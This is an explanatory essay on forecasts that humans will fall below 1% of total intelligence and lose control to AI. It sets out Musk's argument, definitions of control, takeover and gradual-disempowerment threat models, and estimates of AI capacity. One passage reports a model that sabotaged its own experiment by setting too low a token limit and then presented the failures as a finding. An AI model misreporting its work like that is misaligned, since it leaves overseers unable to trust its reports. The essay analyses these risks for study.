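# Will humans become a negligible share of total intelligence, and could they stay in control?

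## The claim that humans will be under 1% of all intelligence

The human share of total intelligence is the fraction of all useful thinking done by people rather than by artificial intelligence (AI) systems, assuming the two can be added together. It has been close to 100% throughout history. The heads of at least two large AI companies expect it to fall below half within a few years. One of them is Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. He expects the share to later fall below 1%, and doubts that people could then remain in charge.

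Musk made the claim in early 2026 on Cheeky Pint, an interview programme hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison, who questioned him alongside the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Musk said AI would exceed the sum of all human intelligence in perhaps five or six years, and that if the trend continued, humans would "at some point" account for less than 1% of the total. Patel asked whether a small minority of humans should still control the AIs. Musk found it "difficult to imagine" that humans with 1% of the combined intelligence would be in charge. Later in the conversation, he considered a case with a million times more silicon intelligence than biological, and said it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control". He would instead rely on giving AI good values.

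Only the crossing point has a date in that forecast. How soon the 1% would follow depends on the rate of growth. Write H for human thinking and A for AI thinking in the same unit, and the human share is

s = H / (H + A).

When AI does as much thinking as all humans combined, the human share of the total is one half. For that share to fall below 1%, AI must do more than 99 times as much thinking as humans. In January 2026, Musk told the podcast Moonshots that AI would pass all humans combined by 2030 and was improving about tenfold a year, Fortune reported. If tenfold improvement means ten times as much thinking, AI would go from matching human thinking to doing 99 times as much in two years, and a million times as much in six. If AI thinking doubled each year instead, reaching 99 times would take nearly seven years, and reaching a million times would take nearly twenty.

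In July 2026 Musk gave much the same timetable to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he puts the crossing roughly five years away and expects AI to be "far greater" than the sum of human intelligence within ten. Minton Beddoes then asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years. "I think it is unlikely," he answered, evidently referring to humans still being in control, and he compared people with chimpanzees. Minton Beddoes therefore supplied the ten-year period in that exchange, and Musk gave a judgement of likelihood. The full title of a shorter cut, The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), presents his answer as an unqualified prediction.

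Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects the crossing sooner. He told the India AI Impact Summit that data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than everything outside them by the end of 2028, Outlook Business reported. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* also reports that he called for a global body to coordinate the governance of AI. This suggests he thinks human government will still matter, so one can apparently accept the forecast without accepting Musk's conclusion.

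An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training finds those numbers by adjusting the program repeatedly until it predicts text or completes tasks well. Inference means running the model to do work, and a count of AI thinking would mostly be a count of inference. Musk told Collison and Patel that most AI computing will be inference, and that inference already makes up most of training too. Training and inference both need compute, the computing power of chips, which engineers usually measure in operations per second, or FLOP/s. Language models read and write tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human input. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims match those of the people it should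 serve.

### Where the idea comes from

This worry dates back to the earliest computers. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester, argued that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Because machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, he said people should expect them at some stage "to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. It is unclear how seriously he meant this. *Irony with a Point*, a study of his remarks, places the line about taking control in a passage about people's feelings towards such machines, especially those of intellectuals who fear for their jobs. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another 1951 statement in which Turing allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at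 strategic moments".

The statistician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine was the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote this line usually leave out the proviso. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, where Good wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early.

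Turing's and Good's arguments each need only one sufficiently capable machine. The comparison with humanity as a whole comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his calculation. Kurzweil estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ computations per second by the early 2030s, and the world to spend about $10¹² a year on computing. That would pay for a billion $1,000 purchases, so each year's new machines would add 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations per second, as much as all of humanity. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ computations per second, which would give each year's new machines a billion times humanity's computing capacity.

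AI Impacts found gaps in this argument. Kurzweil compared one year's production of computing hardware with all existing human brains, though this mismatch matters little if hardware lasts only a few years. The larger problem is that hardware alone doesn't produce intelligence. Kurzweil acknowledged this, but expected that studying the brain would eventually yield the necessary software.

### The argument in four premises

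Musk never laid his reasoning out step by step. To get from computers to a loss of control, it needs something like this:

1. Thinking by people and thinking by AI have a common unit, so that one can add them up.
2. The AI part grows so much faster than the human part that the human share falls below 1%.
3. A large majority of the intelligence brings a large majority of the power.
4. The rest cannot control whoever holds that power.

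Therefore humans will not be in charge.

Whether human and machine intelligence can be measured in a common unit is largely a conceptual question, though partly an empirical one. Musk suggested in passing that we ask how many petawatts of intelligence will be silicon and how many biological. A petawatt is a million gigawatts, and Patel put all the AI computing in the world at 20 to 25 gigawatts. But watts measure electricity, and an inefficient chip can draw as much of it as an efficient one while doing far less work. We can check whether several reasonable units give roughly the same answer. If they give dates decades apart for when machine intelligence equals human intelligence, the "less than 1%" figure depends as much on the choice of unit as on the world.

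The growth premise is an empirical forecast that can be checked over time against chip output, electricity supply and the work that AI systems complete. Musk's long-run case is mostly about energy. He argues that chip production is growing exponentially while electricity output outside China is nearly flat, so the computing has to go into orbit. Within five years, he expects SpaceX to launch a few hundred gigawatts of it a year. Patel estimated that launching 100 gigawatts in a year would take about 10,000 flights of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, or more than one an hour. The forecast therefore depends on factories and launch pads as well as software, and Musk has missed ambitious production targets before.

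The evidence on whether intelligence leads to power comes from economics and history, namely what happens to the income of a worker or a machine when its kind becomes abundant, and how often the most intelligent party has ruled. Musk's own position is some evidence against the premise that whoever has most of the intelligence holds power. According to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he holds more than 80% of the voting shares in SpaceX, yet he surely does far less than 1% of the thinking there. A defender can answer that his votes count only because courts and employees treat them as binding, and that the people involved are all humans of roughly his own ability. But the defender must then explain why AI systems would stop treating such arrangements as binding, and their share of total intelligence does not explain that. The premise also treats "AI" as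 one party. AI systems that do 99% of the thinking would not necessarily act as a bloc if they served rival companies and governments.

The last premise is that no method of control can keep working as the gap in intelligence widens, so finding one that does would refute it. Evidence comes from experiments in which people or weaker AI models supervise stronger ones, and from the long experience of owners, voters and courts with experts who know more than they do. Failures in such experiments would make the premise more likely but would not prove it.

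Musk's comparison with chimpanzees is meant to support both of the last two premises. He told Minton Beddoes that the gap between AI and humans would be vastly greater than the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and that nobody can imagine the chimpanzees in charge. That is a claim about how much cleverer one mind is than another, whereas the 1% is a claim about quantity. A hundred thousand copies of a mediocre clerk would add a great deal to total intelligence but might never outwit anybody, while one machine of the sort Good described could be dangerous even if it made up a tiny share of the total. Humans are both cleverer and far more numerous than chimpanzees, so the comparison cannot show whether ability or numbers put humans in charge. It also leaves out that people train AI models, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans turned out. Patel had raised the same comparison as a worry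 on Cheeky Pint, observing that humans are not trying to expand the chimpanzees' range. Musk replied that people have set up protected zones and have chosen not to exterminate the animals. In that picture, the weaker party survives only because the stronger party chooses to let it, which can fairly be described as having lost control.

The forecast in the first two premises could be true without the inference in the last two, and vice versa. Humans might fall below 1% of all intelligence and still be in control. They might also lose control to a few capable systems while still doing most of the world's thinking, or before anyone has worked out how to measure the total.

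### What it means to be in control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even long discussions of losing control seldom establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or to "set and get goals". The outcome must not be certain anyway, so wanting the sun to rise does not amount to controlling it. Luck does not count either, so a lottery winner who hoped to win did not control the draw. Control also includes choosing goals, so people who got everything they currently wanted but could no longer change their goals would have lost an essential part of it.

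Chin and colleagues list four things that a person, a company or humanity as a whole needs to be in control. The first is the ability to set goals and change them later. The second is a working control loop, which senses what is going on, decides what to do and intervenes. The third is "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics (the study of regulation and feedback) for having enough different responses to cope with whatever gets in the way. The fourth is helpers whose goals agree well enough with those of the party they help. A human share of 1% most directly threatens the control loop and requisite variety, since a small party may notice too little, too late, and have too few possible responses. It has much less to do with whether the helpers' goals agree with human goals.

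The same paper separates two kinds of control that people often confuse. The first is control over AI systems, the power to constrain or correct what they do. The second is people's control over their own affairs, such as a reliable food supply or courts that work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the first sense. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, loss of control in the report means that at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. Chin and colleagues focus mainly on the second kind, and observe that writers often assume that losing the first means losing the second without showing how.

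Humans can keep control of AI while losing control of their own affairs, or the reverse. When people flood a court with fake evidence that AI made for them, the court loses some control over its own work, even though every AI system did exactly what its user asked. Conversely, Chin and colleagues hold that humanity might keep control of what it cares about even without direct control over AI systems. Musk's remark on Cheeky Pint was about being "in charge of AI". When Minton Beddoes asked him whether humans would be in control in general, his answer moved from the narrow claim to the broad one. It also matters who is in control. A company might keep firm control of its AI systems while the citizens of the country around it lost control of nearly everything else.

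People could lose control of their own affairs in two ways. In a takeover, AI systems seize power against human resistance. In gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in work, government and culture, without AI seizing power. Chin and colleagues summarize this as a process in which economies, cultures and states drift away from what people want as the incentives tying them to people weaken, until humans can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

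The human share of intelligence matters more for gradual disempowerment than for a sudden takeover. A takeover requires AI systems whose aims conflict with people's and that have enough ability in the right places, such as computer networks. That could happen while the human share is still above half, and it need not happen at 1% if the systems have no such aims. Gradual disempowerment would come from AI replacing people. Governments and employers listen to people partly because they need their work and taxes, and that reason weakens as AI does more of the thinking, even if each system faithfully obeys its owner. Good alignment would therefore remove much of the danger of a takeover but might do little to prevent gradual disempowerment. However, signs of gradual disempowerment would probably appear years in advance, in wages and in how many official decisions people still make themselves.

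## How a share of total intelligence could be measured

The formula s = H / (H + A) needs one unit for both kinds of thinking. There is no natural one, so estimates start with something countable on the AI side, such as chips or words, and multiply it by an exchange rate:

A = k × n,

where n is the number of AI units and k is how much human thinking each of them is worth. People can count n fairly well. Most of the disagreement is about k, and each of the four obvious units (power, computer operations, tokens and working hours) amounts to a different guess at it.

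### Power, operations and tokens

Musk's suggestion of comparing watts is the easiest to carry out. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 8.2 billion brains draw about 165 gigawatts. Against the top of Patel's early 2026 range for AI, 20 to 25 gigawatts, the human share is

s = 165 / (165 + 25) ≈ 87%.

If AI computing has doubled its power draw since then, the share is about 77%.

Even this simple sum depends on what is counted. A data centre uses roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A brain also needs a body, which uses about 100 watts at rest, so anyone who counts whole data centres should arguably count whole people. Humanity then draws 820 gigawatts, and its share rises to 97%.

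A bigger problem is that chips differ greatly in efficiency. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a benchmark that replays real sessions of AI agents writing software and measures how many agents a system can serve at once at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that Nvidia's GB300 system served about 61,400 agents per megawatt, or 16 watts per agent, which is slightly less than a brain uses. The older H200 served about 2,600, or 385 watts per agent. So 25 gigawatts would run about 1.5 billion of these agents on the newer chips but only 65 million on the older ones, even though both would count the same in watts.

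Counting operations per second avoids that problem, but it requires knowing how many operations a brain performs. The standard estimate comes from a 2020 report that Joe Carlsmith wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of his methods starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. If neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 operations, imitating a brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the brain at the tasks it performs, given the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

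At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, 8.2 billion human brains total 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, about a twelfth of Kurzweil's figure for humanity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives enough detail for a rough AI total. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 27,000 racks of its GB200 chips, rated at 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per rack, and 21,000 racks of GB300 chips, rated at 1.08 × 10¹⁸, for a total of 4.2 × 10²² FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that those chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute, which puts the world total at around 10²³ FLOP/s. This figure is generous to AI, because the ratings are for the chips' fastest and least precise arithmetic and chips in use rarely reach them, but the human share is still about 99%.

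The 99% figure depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. With Carlsmith's low figure of 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain, humanity totals 8.2 × 10²² FLOP/s and its share is about 45%, which means AI had already passed humans by the end of 2025. With his high figure of 10¹⁷, the human share is 99.99%. Nobody knows enough about the brain to rule out either figure.

Counting operations also mismeasures the AI side. To write each token, a chip must fetch the model's weights and the record of the conversation so far from memory, and its arithmetic units are often idle while it does. Chip designers can therefore speed up AI a great deal by improving memory and the links between chips, without adding arithmetic capacity. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

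Counting tokens comes closer to measuring what people mean by thinking. Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, which is 8.4 tokens a second at three quarters of a word per token. If 8.2 billion people think at that speed for sixteen hours a day, humanity produces about 46 billion tokens a second, averaged over the whole day. The newsletter Exponential View estimated that all AI providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. That gives a human share of 46 / (46 + 5), or 90%.

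However, most of those 5 billion tokens are ones that AI models read rather than write. A request might include 8,000 tokens of background for every 1,000 that the model writes. If that ratio held everywhere, AI would write some 570 million tokens a second and the human share would be nearly 99%. Existing chips also have spare capacity. Epoch AI calculated that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate up to 20 billion tokens a second with the large Chinese model Kimi K2.6, or as few as 500 million if every request carried 128,000 tokens of background.

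Human and AI tokens aren't equivalent either. At Epoch AI's rate, a person thinks about 30,000 tokens in an hour. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million on software tasks that take a person an hour, so each of its tokens did between a third and a thirtieth as much work as a human token. In translation, GPT-5 needed far fewer tokens than a human translator would use.

### Counting AI workers

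Measuring AI's work by how many people it would take to do it avoids comparing watts and words. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) tried to estimate how many full-time people OpenAI could replace if it used all its inference chips on tasks that AI could already perform.

They first estimated, in two ways, how many tokens OpenAI could generate in a day. The first estimate used computing power. Press reports suggested that the company had chips for inference equivalent to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Assuming that the chips reach 5% to 30% of their rated speed, they perform around 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate used ChatGPT's traffic. About 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each makes 16 trillion tokens, and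 adding a quarter for business customers makes 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

Then they needed the number of tokens in a person's working day. At 380 words a minute, eight hours comes to about 240,000 tokens, and dividing 19 trillion by that gives 80 million workers. But this treats a GPT-5 token as equal to a human one, which is inconsistent with the results on the software tasks. Those tasks came from METR, which tests AI models on work it has also timed people doing, and they took 100,000 to a million tokens for each hour of human work. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the answer falls to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Weighing both conversions, Denain and colleagues estimated a median of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

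They also tried the older method of dividing compute by the needs of a brain. A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in 24 hours, so 10²⁵ operations equal the work of about 116,000 brains, which they round to 100,000 workers. They call this about 500 times smaller than their own estimate, but their estimate of 7 million is only 70 times larger. Part of the gap arises because this method assumes each brain works around the clock, while the token method assumes people work eight hours. If the brains also worked eight hours a day, the same chips would be worth about 350,000 workers.

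The rest of the gap comes from how much computation a thought takes. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 8.4 tokens a second, a brain uses about 10¹⁴ operations for each token of thought, several hundred times as many as GPT-5. GPT-5 uses more tokens on the same task, which offsets some of that advantage. It still needs much less computation than a brain for tasks it can do, perhaps because a brain is also busy seeing, moving and remembering, or because 10¹⁵ is too high. Dividing by brain compute assumes that AI needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work. For some tasks it clearly doesn't, so the worker count is the better guide to those tasks, but it doesn't cover the others.

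About 3.6 billion people have jobs worldwide. Adding 7 million AI workers would leave humans with 99.8% of the working hours, and adding 300 million, the top of the interval, would leave them with 92%. But OpenAI was only part of the industry. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

A year later Epoch AI estimated the number of AI agents worldwide, counting each continuously running session of a model like those behind coding tools such as Claude Code as one agent. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises the method. High-bandwidth memory is the scarcest part of an AI chip, so Epoch used projected shipments of it from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many chips manufacturers can make. It then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each can run at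 once. For the most capable models, this gives 33 to 171 million agents.

An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, whereas a full-time job takes about 40, so each agent supplies the hours of 4.2 employees. Multiplying through gives 139 to 718 million full-time jobs, which agrees with the 140 to 720 million that Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports. The human share of all working hours would then be between

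3.6 / (3.6 + 0.72) ≈ 83% and 3.6 / (3.6 + 0.14) ≈ 96%.

The choice of model affects this calculation more than anything else. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the most demanding model Epoch AI considered, the result is 30 to 60 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, it is 1.9 billion on the same chips. Those 1.9 billion agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers, and the human share would fall to 31%. Switching to a less capable model would therefore raise AI's share of the thinking above half, which is a strange property for a measure of intelligence.

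All these figures describe what the hardware could do if every chip shipped were installed and ran agents constantly. Some chips will be used to train new models or sit idle until there is a building to house them, and there may not be enough paying customers for the rest. When Li and Bye estimate revenue, they assume that only 20% of the compute serves customers. If the same fraction is applied to the agents, they do the work of 28 to 144 million jobs, and the human share is 96% to 99%. The count also treats an hour of an agent's time as equal to an hour of a person's, regardless of how much each gets done.

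The human share also depends on which human hours are counted. Li and Bye point out that the agents could easily work more hours than the 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, but this compares the whole world's chips with one country's workers. People also think outside paid work, and counting every waking hour of 8.2 billion people would raise the human share to between 97% and 99%.

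The table sets out the main estimate in each unit.

| Unit | Humans | AI | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 165 GW | 20–25 GW, early 2026 | 87–89% |
| Operations | 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s | about 10²³ FLOP/s, end of 2025 | 99% |
| Tokens | 46 billion a second | 5 billion a second, early 2026 | 90% |
| Working hours | 3.6 billion jobs | 140–720 million jobs, chips shipped 2025–2027 | 83–96% |

Humans are well ahead in all four rows, but by different margins. AI would have to grow about sevenfold to match people in power and about eightyfold to match them in operations. If AI thinking grew tenfold a year, it would match people in operations about a year later than in power. If it only doubled each year, the gap would be three and a half years. The choice among these four units therefore shifts the date by years rather than decades. Carlsmith's range for the brain makes the date more uncertain,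 because it spans a factor of 10,000, which AI would take four years to cover at tenfold annual growth or thirteen years if it doubled annually.

### Whether the thinking adds up

Ants are a good test for any unit of intelligence that counts hardware. A team led by Patrick Schultheiss estimated in 2022 that there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ants on Earth. At the commonly quoted 250,000 neurons per ant, they have 5 × 10²¹ neurons in total. Humans have about 86 billion neurons each and 7 × 10²⁰ in total, so by this measure ants have about seven times as much intelligence as humans, and the human share of the combined total is 12%. The figure of 250,000 is rough, since ant species vary a good deal in brain size, but ants would have as many neurons as humans even at 35,000 each.

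Nobody concludes that ants do most of the world's thinking just because there are 2 × 10¹⁶ of them. No number of ants can do a tax return, so for that job k is zero and so is the total. This is a fair objection to adding up neurons, watts or operations without asking what they accomplish. It is a weaker objection to Epoch AI's worker counts, which start from tasks that AI does complete. Whether it applies to those counts at all depends on what happens when one adds up thinkers who can all do the job.

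Physicists distinguish quantities that add, such as mass, from quantities that don't, such as temperature. When two litres of water, both at 50 degrees, are poured together, the mass doubles but the temperature stays at 50. Ability is like temperature in this respect. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score of general capability, on which Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Two models that score 87 are not equivalent to one that scores 174. We can hope to add up the work done at a given level of ability, but that only makes sense for some kinds of work.

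In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner distinguished between kinds of group task. In some, such as shovelling snow, a group's output is the sum of what its members do. In others, such as solving a riddle, the group does as well as its best member, provided that the others recognise the right answer. Much paid thinking is of the first kind. Twice as many bookkeepers can keep twice as many books, so it makes sense to measure the human share of such work.

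Adding more people helps very little with solving riddles. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 people picked at random will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. So having a thousand times as many people raises the best person's ability by only 1.7 standard deviations. Suppose a machine were one standard deviation above the cleverest person alive. It would add very little to the total amount of thinking, but if the bell curve held that far out, which nobody can check, humanity would need more than a thousand times its present population to expect to produce someone as able.

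A further problem with AI systems is that thousands of agents may all be copies of one model. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, ten attempts that fail for unrelated reasons have a 65% chance of including a success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but if every copy has the same blind spot, ten attempts are no better than one. Real copies fall in between, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Copying also has an advantage. Denain and colleagues point out that if millions of digital workers could learn on the job and pool what they learned, they would accumulate knowledge much faster than people, who have to be taught separately. Much human thinking is duplicated too, such as when thirty students do the same homework.

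Thinking speed also complicates the measurement. The *Compute Forecast* for the scenario AI 2027 projected that a leading company would be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed. Multiplying the two gives the equivalent of 50 million people. But each copy could do a year's thinking in about a week, which no number of people could do if every step depended on the one before. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, any number of extra workers can finish it at most ten times sooner, whereas a team that thinks 50 times faster can finish it 50 times sooner, as long as thinking is all that takes time.

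For the same reason, a large number of agents may achieve less than their number suggests. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress might be limited by how well anyone can divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Human organisations face this limit too, and have spent centuries working on it. AI agents might coordinate better than people do, since they can exchange long documents in seconds, but we can't tell from the number of agents whether they will.

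The most direct evidence on what an AI working hour is worth comes from giving AI real work. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers gave six models 11 tasks taken from jobs at the organisation, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They marked each result against the standards they apply to employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

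Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks had a person submitted it, so this result should not be read as two thirds of an employee. The models may also have earned their marks on the easier parts. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models under test. A person has to spend time catching mistakes like that, and k is negative for any task that takes longer to check than to do oneself.

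The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. The researchers dropped basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable one on the first try most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. For basic charts, an hour of AI time may therefore be worth a great many human hours.

The following month Epoch AI again tested six models, this time including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability. A leading score on that index therefore does not guarantee that an hour of a model's time can replace an hour of an employee's.

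These tasks come from one small organisation, and research may be harder to automate than most office work, but a broader test gives a similar result. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and asks human judges whether a paying client would accept the work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8% of the projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test came out. The agent's hours on the other 84% would still have counted in full towards AI's share of the total, though they produced nothing a client would pay for.

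Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about using AI, calls this uneven profile "jagged". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judges that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but still falls well behind people in important parts of many of them. His definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, and he adds that computer use is only one of many tasks in most jobs. An hour of AI time is therefore worth many human hours at some tasks and none at others, so any single k is an average that depends on the mix of tasks.

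Different kinds of things can sometimes be measured on a common scale. Horsepower is a useful rating for engines, even though engines can't do everything horses can, because buyers mostly wanted horses for pulling. Economists add haircuts to steel by weighting each by its price, and thinking could be weighted the same way. Without weights of some kind, the statement that humans do 90% of the thinking means only that they account for 90% of whatever unit was counted.

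For the human share to fall below 1%, AI would have to do the equivalent of more than 99 times the work of 3.6 billion human workers, or about 356 billion jobs. If the chips shipped through 2027 supply as many working hours as 140 to 720 million jobs, each of those AI jobs would have to be worth between 500 and 2,500 human ones. Thinking 50 times faster would cover part of that, if the quality held up. The remaining factor of 10 to 50 would have to come from more chips, models that need less computing power, or better thinking, and no one knows how to measure the last of these.

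## How fast AI capacity is growing and when it could pass humanity's

AI capacity can grow through more chips, models that need less computing for the same thought, and models that think better. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the first two together increase the number of AIs the world can run at a given level of ability about 25-fold every year.

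### The 25-fold projection

Their first input is price. OpenAI launched GPT-3.5 in late 2022 at $20 per million tokens. By March 2025 a faster model with a better score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost around $0.04. That is a 500-fold fall in under three years, or very roughly tenfold a year. Their second input is chips. The computing power available for inference was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If each chip can run ten times as many AIs as a year ago, and there is 2.5 times as much chip capacity, the number of AIs grows by

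10 × 2.5 = 25 times a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort. This is the ratio of two percentage growth rates. AI effort grows 25-fold a year, or by 2,400%, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%. Growth in human researchers barely affects the human share, since it only lowers AI's relative growth from 25-fold to 24-fold a year.

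MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably match human research effort within two decades, and perhaps well within one. Research effort is much narrower than total intelligence. They measure it by the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution to science and technology, which leaves out most of what nurses, judges and parents think about. The world has roughly ten million researchers and 8 billion people, so an AI workforce that had just matched the researchers would have to grow another 800-fold to match everybody, even if it could do everyone else's thinking equally well. That would take about two years if it grew 25-fold a year, and about four if it grew fivefold.

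They also worked out slower cases, because they expect the growth in computing to run into limits. In the first, the largest training runs grow 10,000-fold over a decade, algorithms become 1,000 times more efficient and inference computing grows 10,000-fold. Training counts because developers can use better training to make a smaller model that is as able as the old one but needs less computing to run. Multiplied together, these gains make AI effort grow 10¹¹-fold, or about 12-fold a year on average. In their conservative case, which covers the decade after AI matches human researchers, training runs have stopped growing. Algorithms still improve 2.5-fold a year and inference computing doubles each year, so AI effort grows fivefold a year.

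### The same sum with 2026 data

Prices have since fallen a little faster than they assumed. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates that this is four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing.

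Replacing the tenfold figure with 13 gives 2.5 × 13 ≈ 33-fold growth a year, but that counts some of the progress twice. AI gets cheaper partly because chips get better, and the 2.5-fold growth in computing power already includes better chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. Removing that gain leaves 13 / 1.49 ≈ 8.7, which gives 8.7 × 2.5 ≈ 22-fold growth a year. The same correction cuts MacAskill and Moorhouse's original 25-fold figure to about 17-fold. The correction assumes that prices follow costs, which they may not while AI companies compete for customers.

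Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far slower fall in prices after collecting about 21,000 posted prices for more than 3,000 models and adjusting them for quality. The adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The two results differ partly because Roodman looked for the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu measured the whole market, including buyers who stay with more expensive models. If prices halve each year, AI thinking grows about 3.5-fold instead of 22-fold. Zhu's figure is fragile, however, because leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data shifts it by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of its size.

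Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, increased token use faster than token prices fell. If that continued, the number of tasks AI completes could grow only as fast as spending on AI. However, buyers may be choosing harder tasks.

The chip input has held up better. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Google's chips show no such lull, as the computing power of those that its partner Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

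The world's capacity to run AI agents grew even faster, 4.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI. This figure assumes the model stays the same, so it excludes gains from better software. But companies tend to use those gains to run more capable models, which need more computing. Growth of around fivefold a year is therefore a reasonable guess for the number of agents at the frontier, while 20-fold or more is a guess for the number at a fixed level of ability.

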